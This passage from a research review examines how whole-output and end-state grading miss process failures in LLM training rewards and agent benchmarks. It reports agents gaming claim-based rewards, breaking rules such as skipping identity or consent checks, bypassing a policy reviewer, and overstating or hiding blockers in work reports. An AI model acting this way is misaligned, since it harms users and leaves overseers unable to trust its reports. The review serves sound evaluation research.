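| No training | 25% | 0.48 | 20.8% |
| G only | 55% | 0.43 | 10.8% |
| Checklist only | 13% | 0.71 | 37.6% |
| G, checklist and preference | 36% | 0.65 | 29.2% |

The reward based only on G, which is also all-or-nothing, made answers less detailed and creative writing worse. Binary RAR largely avoided these problems on general requests, perhaps because it ignores claims that are merely unsupported. The evaluation measured coverage with the same kind of checklist used in training, so the coverage gains probably overstate the improvement a reader would notice.

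In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built checklists from facts that the original model could already state. They sampled eight answers per question, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and kept the supported ones that mattered. During training, a separate model scored the truthfulness of each claim without running a search.

With the truthfulness reward alone, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved its precision on questions based on Wikipedia from 43.5% to 72.4%, but its recall fell from 0.66 to 0.37. The checklist rewards alone left both figures nearly unchanged. Combining the truthfulness and checklist rewards gave 55.2% precision and a recall of 0.68.

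In the same study, adding the number of claims to a precision reward raised the win rate on one benchmark from 29.6% to 70.3%. At Meta, adding a count term lowered the win rate. The results may differ because the model in Li and colleagues' comparison tended to include too little in its responses, while Meta's was already producing more supported claims than before training. All of these rewards still apply to the whole response, which the team lists as a limitation.

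### Labelling the reasoning behind an answer

Luo and colleagues used claim checks to create training examples instead of rewards. They split a model's written reasoning into steps, ran VeriScore on each step, and labelled it reliable if enough of its claims had support. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer to remove or soften anything that depended on unreliable steps. The model learned to write the reasoning, the labels and the revised answer.

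For Qwen3-14B, average F1 rose from 67.5 to 73.1. Training on the revised answers without the labels raised it to only about 69.7, so more than half of the gain came from learning to mark doubtful steps. Switching some labels from unreliable to reliable as the model worked made its answers longer, which suggests that it used the labels to decide what to include.

The method still depends on VeriScore for both labels and evaluation. But it uses the location of each error, and it also applies to the reasoning before the answer, which Meta's reward never checks.

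### When claim-level judgement helps and when models can game it

A claim-based score is easy to game when the model decides which claims to make. If 12 of 20 claims are right, precision is 60%. Adding 20 true generalities raises it to 80% without correcting any errors. Padding doesn't help under an all-or-nothing verdict, because true sentences can't make up for a false one, but the model can still game the verdict by deleting everything it is unsure of. Summing step rewards also encourages padding, while taking their minimum encourages writing very little.

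Claim-level judgement is more useful when nearly every answer contains an error, because a strict verdict on the whole answer would then give good and bad drafts the same score of zero. It is safer when the reward also specifies what the answer must cover, or at least checks relevance. When a model can often write an answer that passes as a whole, a single verdict can work about as well and takes less time. Binary RAR processed answers two to four times as fast as VeriScore.

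Claim checks also show where the errors are. Averaging the checks into one reward discards this information, which the toxicity experiment suggests can improve training even when the total reward stays the same.

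## Audits of evaluations that grade only the end result

Most benchmarks for agents also use whole-output labels, because they grade only how a run ends. In τ-bench, a widely used customer service benchmark, a language model plays a customer with a request, such as a refund or a different flight. The agent can look up and change records, and the benchmark mainly checks whether the database ends in the expected state. An agent that changes the right booking without asking for the required confirmation can therefore get full marks. In 2026, several teams graded the same runs on both the end state and the agent's actions.

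### Successes that broke a rule

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three models on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, with four attempts per task. GPT-5 then checked six things about each run: whether the agent followed the company's policy, described that policy correctly, did what it told the customer it had done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes, and answered their questions. The stricter score counts a run only if it reached the right end state and passed all six checks.

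| Model | Retail, end state | Retail, with checks | Airline, end state | Airline, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one check, depending on the model and the domain. In retail, the checks also reversed the ranking of Kimi and Mistral.

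The team read all 131 flagged airline successes by hand and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. They did not check the runs that the judge had passed, so the number of missed violations is unknown. GPT-5 was both the judge and the best-scoring agent, and it may have missed more violations in its own runs, which would skew the comparison.

The violations also differ a lot in seriousness. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, extracted rules from the agents' instructions in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Of 58 perfect-scoring runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 48 broke at least one rule. But 449 of the model's 723 violations across all its runs consisted of writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which need not affect the result. OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes changed an account without verifying the customer's identity, which is much more dangerous.

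*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tests agents that help simulated patients get care, for example by finding out which insurer will pay for a walker and then ordering it. A program, rather than a language model, checks each action as the agent takes it. The agent must have permission for protected actions, confirm facts before using them, and avoid a list of prohibited actions. Across 14 models, 921 of 1,974 runs reached every required outcome, but 254 of those 921 (28%) broke a rule. In 164 of the 254, the agent lacked a necessary permission, such as the patient's consent to share records. A language model translated the agents' messages into actions, so its mistakes could still affect the grades.

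When the team gave two of the models a route known to be valid, the share of runs that passed everything rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. These models could evidently follow the rules when given a valid route.

Agents can also skip a check meant to catch their mistakes. *EAIR* (2026) describes a company workflow with several agents, only one of which reviewed decisions against company policy. It reports that the workflow bypassed that reviewer in 62.1% of episodes. A score for the final decision would not reveal the missing review.

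End-state grading can also undervalue good work. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) points out that an agent can investigate a patient's record properly and still reach the wrong verdict because it misread one result. The benchmark therefore scores the investigation and the verdict separately.

### Why the rates vary so widely

The highest rates of process failure among runs with the right outcome come from audits with broad sets of checks. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took the rules in *CXBench* from real regulations in fields such as banking and insurance. Of 582 runs with the right outcome, 466 (80%) failed a check on the process. In *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026), the figure was 151 of 164 (92%).

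These percentages depend on the tasks and rules researchers choose, so they don't estimate a single underlying rate of misconduct. Researchers choose tasks where procedure matters, and longer lists of rules produce more violations, just as longer answers are more likely to fail an all-or-nothing check of their claims. One mistake can also fail several checks. In the enterprise study, runs failed 6.34 checks on average, which the team traced to 2.65 root causes.

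In a CXBench experiment, a few checks accounted for most of a drop in GPT-5.4's pass rate. Normally the agent prepares a draft, and the software submits it after the customer confirms. Under this arrangement, 20.8% of runs passed every check. When GPT-5.4 could submit directly, only 0.8% did. After the team removed the checks that concerned direct submission, the pass rate was 18.3%.

Judge errors are less likely to explain the 80%. On 120 runs that an expert had reviewed, CXBench's judge was right 88% of the time. About 95% of its "fail" verdicts were correct, but only 70% of its "pass" verdicts were. If those figures held in the main experiment, about 21 of the 466 flagged runs would be clean and about 35 of the 116 runs that passed everything would contain a violation, so the true number of runs with violations would be slightly higher than reported. However, the team used the same 120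 runs to refine the judge, so it may be less accurate on other runs.

End-state grades are also noisy. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) reports that identical reruns of one model changed whether its answer was correct on 8% of questions. In a pilot test of another model, all ten failures were runs that hit the step limit, so the score partly measured that limit.

This kind of audit can show that an end-state score accepts runs in which the agent broke a rule, and roughly how many such runs it accepts on the tasks covered. But those tasks are not a random sample of what people ask agents to do, so the audit can't show how often agents break rules in ordinary use.

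### What agents report about their work

After a task, people often rely on the agent's own summary, which an end-state check may ignore. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified 339 inaccurate claims in such summaries. In 69% of them, the agent overstated what it had achieved, and in 13% it misdescribed a measurement or the result of a check. One agent reported "All clean" when the surviving output showed only that a check had run. These percentages are shares of the inaccurate claims, so they don't show how often agents make such claims.

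*Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) tested what six models told the user after a tool failed. The models claimed success in 22.8% of responses and invented details in 28.3%. For the three models tested first, the rate of false success was 85.0% when the prompt forced a choice and close to zero when the prompt was neutral, so the overall average depends on the mix of prompts.

Agents sometimes report success falsely because they haven't checked the result. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered websites to make tasks harder. Of the six agents that read pages as text, four declared the task complete in at least 99% of the altered runs, although 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return, received a forged success message from the site, and stopped without looking at the order's status. *Quantifying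 Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Anthropic acknowledges Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

Newer models can report less honestly than older ones. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this problem, which it calls "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. A check of the end state can't detect this change, because it would give a blocked task the same failing grade whether the agent admitted the obstacle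 or hid it.

### Passing tests and mergeable code

A benchmark can also misjudge the end result. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote a checklist based on two conditions. Outcome validity means that a positive grade indicates success at the task. Task validity means that an agent can succeed only if it has the ability being tested. Seven of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed had flaws in outcome validity, and seven had flaws in task validity.

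τ-bench's airline tasks violated the second condition. Some of them ask for something impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, so the correct final database is the original one. An agent that returned empty responses scored 38%, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. It left the database in the right state without ever reading the ticket rules.

SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix reported problems in open-source software, doesn't always meet the first condition, because the project tests it runs on the agent's change (the patch) may miss errors. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions to be wrong for this reason. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that 36.4% of the patches that passed the tests but were certainly incorrect had gone wrong by changing the program's behaviour in ways the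 task didn't call for.

Project maintainers judge patches on more than whether they pass tests. In a comparison published in March 2026, four active maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told whether a person or an AI had written them. The maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, so the researchers divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, scores based on the maintainers' decisions were 24 percentage points lower than scores based on tests.

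Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which better tests could have caught. Others had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which tests of behaviour don't measure. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, couldn't revise their work after feedback. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what current agents could get merged after a round of review.

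### Final answers and full proofs

In mathematics, too, a correct answer can come from unsound work, as the flawed positives in ProcessBench showed. In spring 2025, *Proof or Bluff?*, by Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, used human experts to grade models' full proofs for that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25%, and every other model scored below 5%, although several of them got most answers right on AIME, which grades only final answers. The olympiad problems are also harder than AIME problems, so the difference in grading explains only part of the gap in scores.

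The best systems have since closed this gap on competition problems. In July 2026, Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their AI systems had scored 100% on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs.

According to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with proof code that a computer can check. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every inference in it is valid, so accepting the whole proof also confirms each step, which removes the granularity mismatch. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

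### Equal averages, different failures

A benchmark score is also a single label for a whole set of tasks, because it averages their results. Two models can have the same score but fail on different tasks.

| Task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refund to a card | Pass | Fail |
| Refund to a voucher | Pass | Fail |
| Change of address | Pass | Pass |
| Order status | Pass | Pass |
| Cancelling a flight | Fail | Pass |
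| Rebooking a flight | Fail | Pass |
| Score | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

A shop should choose model A and an airline should choose model B, but the scores provide no basis for preferring either. If two models both score s, the share of tasks that only one of them passes can range from 0 to 2·min(s, 1 − s), so it could be as high as 95% at a score of 52.5%.

Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 both scored 52.5% on BABA-Bench, but Grok did better on the easiest tasks (92.6% against 74.1%) and Opus did better on the medium ones (75.6% against 64.4%). Both scored 29.0% on the hardest. The easiest group had only nine tasks with three runs each, so the difference there is five runs and may be due to chance. On CXBench, glm-5.1 and deepseek-v4-flash both reached the right outcome in 77.5% of runs, but 21.7% of glm-5.1's runs also passed the process checks, compared with 13.3% for deepseek-v4-flash.

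A pattern across models also might not hold within any one model, which is another example of the ecological fallacy. The next table also uses invented data, with 100 runs per model.

| Model | Reached the goal | Followed every rule | Success rate when following the rules | Success rate when breaking one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | 40 | 10 of 40 (25%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| Medium | 60 | 60 | 30 of 60 (50%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
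| Large | 80 | 80 | 60 of 80 (75%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |

Across the three models, a higher success rate always comes with a higher rate of rule-following. Within each model, however, runs that break a rule are more likely to succeed, perhaps because the rules block shortcuts. Training one of these models on its successful runs could therefore teach it to break rules, though someone who saw only the first two columns of figures might expect the opposite. Detecting the pattern within each model requires both grades for each run.

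### Grading against one reference path

Grading the actions can also produce misleading scores if the grader expects one particular sequence. Suppose the reference path for a refund is to open the customer's record, open the order, ask for consent and issue the refund. One agent opens the order before the customer's record, which is harmless. Another issues the refund before asking for consent, which is a serious violation. A grader that compares the actions position by position gives both agents 2 out of 4.

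Sharma and colleagues' tool has a milder form of this problem. It prompts a language model to predict a plan for the task, then penalizes the agent for departing from it. In one run, the agent correctly cancelled two duplicate flight bookings but lost points because it didn't look up the reservations afterwards. Checking them would have been a sensible precaution, but the requirement came from the predicted plan.

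Grading by end state can have the same weakness when a benchmark accepts only one end state. Cao and colleagues found τ-bench tasks whose definitions left out legitimate alternatives. In some, the agent's solution passed a check written in ordinary language but failed the database comparison. In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues ask benchmark designers to include every end state that a successful agent could reach.

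Tests for code can also be too strict. In an audit of coding benchmarks, OpenAI explains that developers write the tests in a pull request (a proposed change to a project) to validate one change, so the tests may reject other correct solutions. Such rejections seem uncommon in the version of SWE-bench that people have screened for overly strict tests. When the maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 problems, they found a valid patch for only one problem. *SWE-ABS* (2026) tries to reduce both kinds of error by adding tests that reject plausible but wrong patches without depending on details of the reference solution.

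For agents, a safer design is to specify conditions that any valid route must meet. BABA-Bench requires the patient's consent before the agent shares records, but it doesn't prescribe the order of unrelated phone calls, and it accepts several end states for some goals. This approach leaves some conduct unchecked, because a program can check only precisely defined conditions. The benchmark's 47 cases contain another 134 rules of conduct that are not graded because applying them would require a judgement about the conversation.
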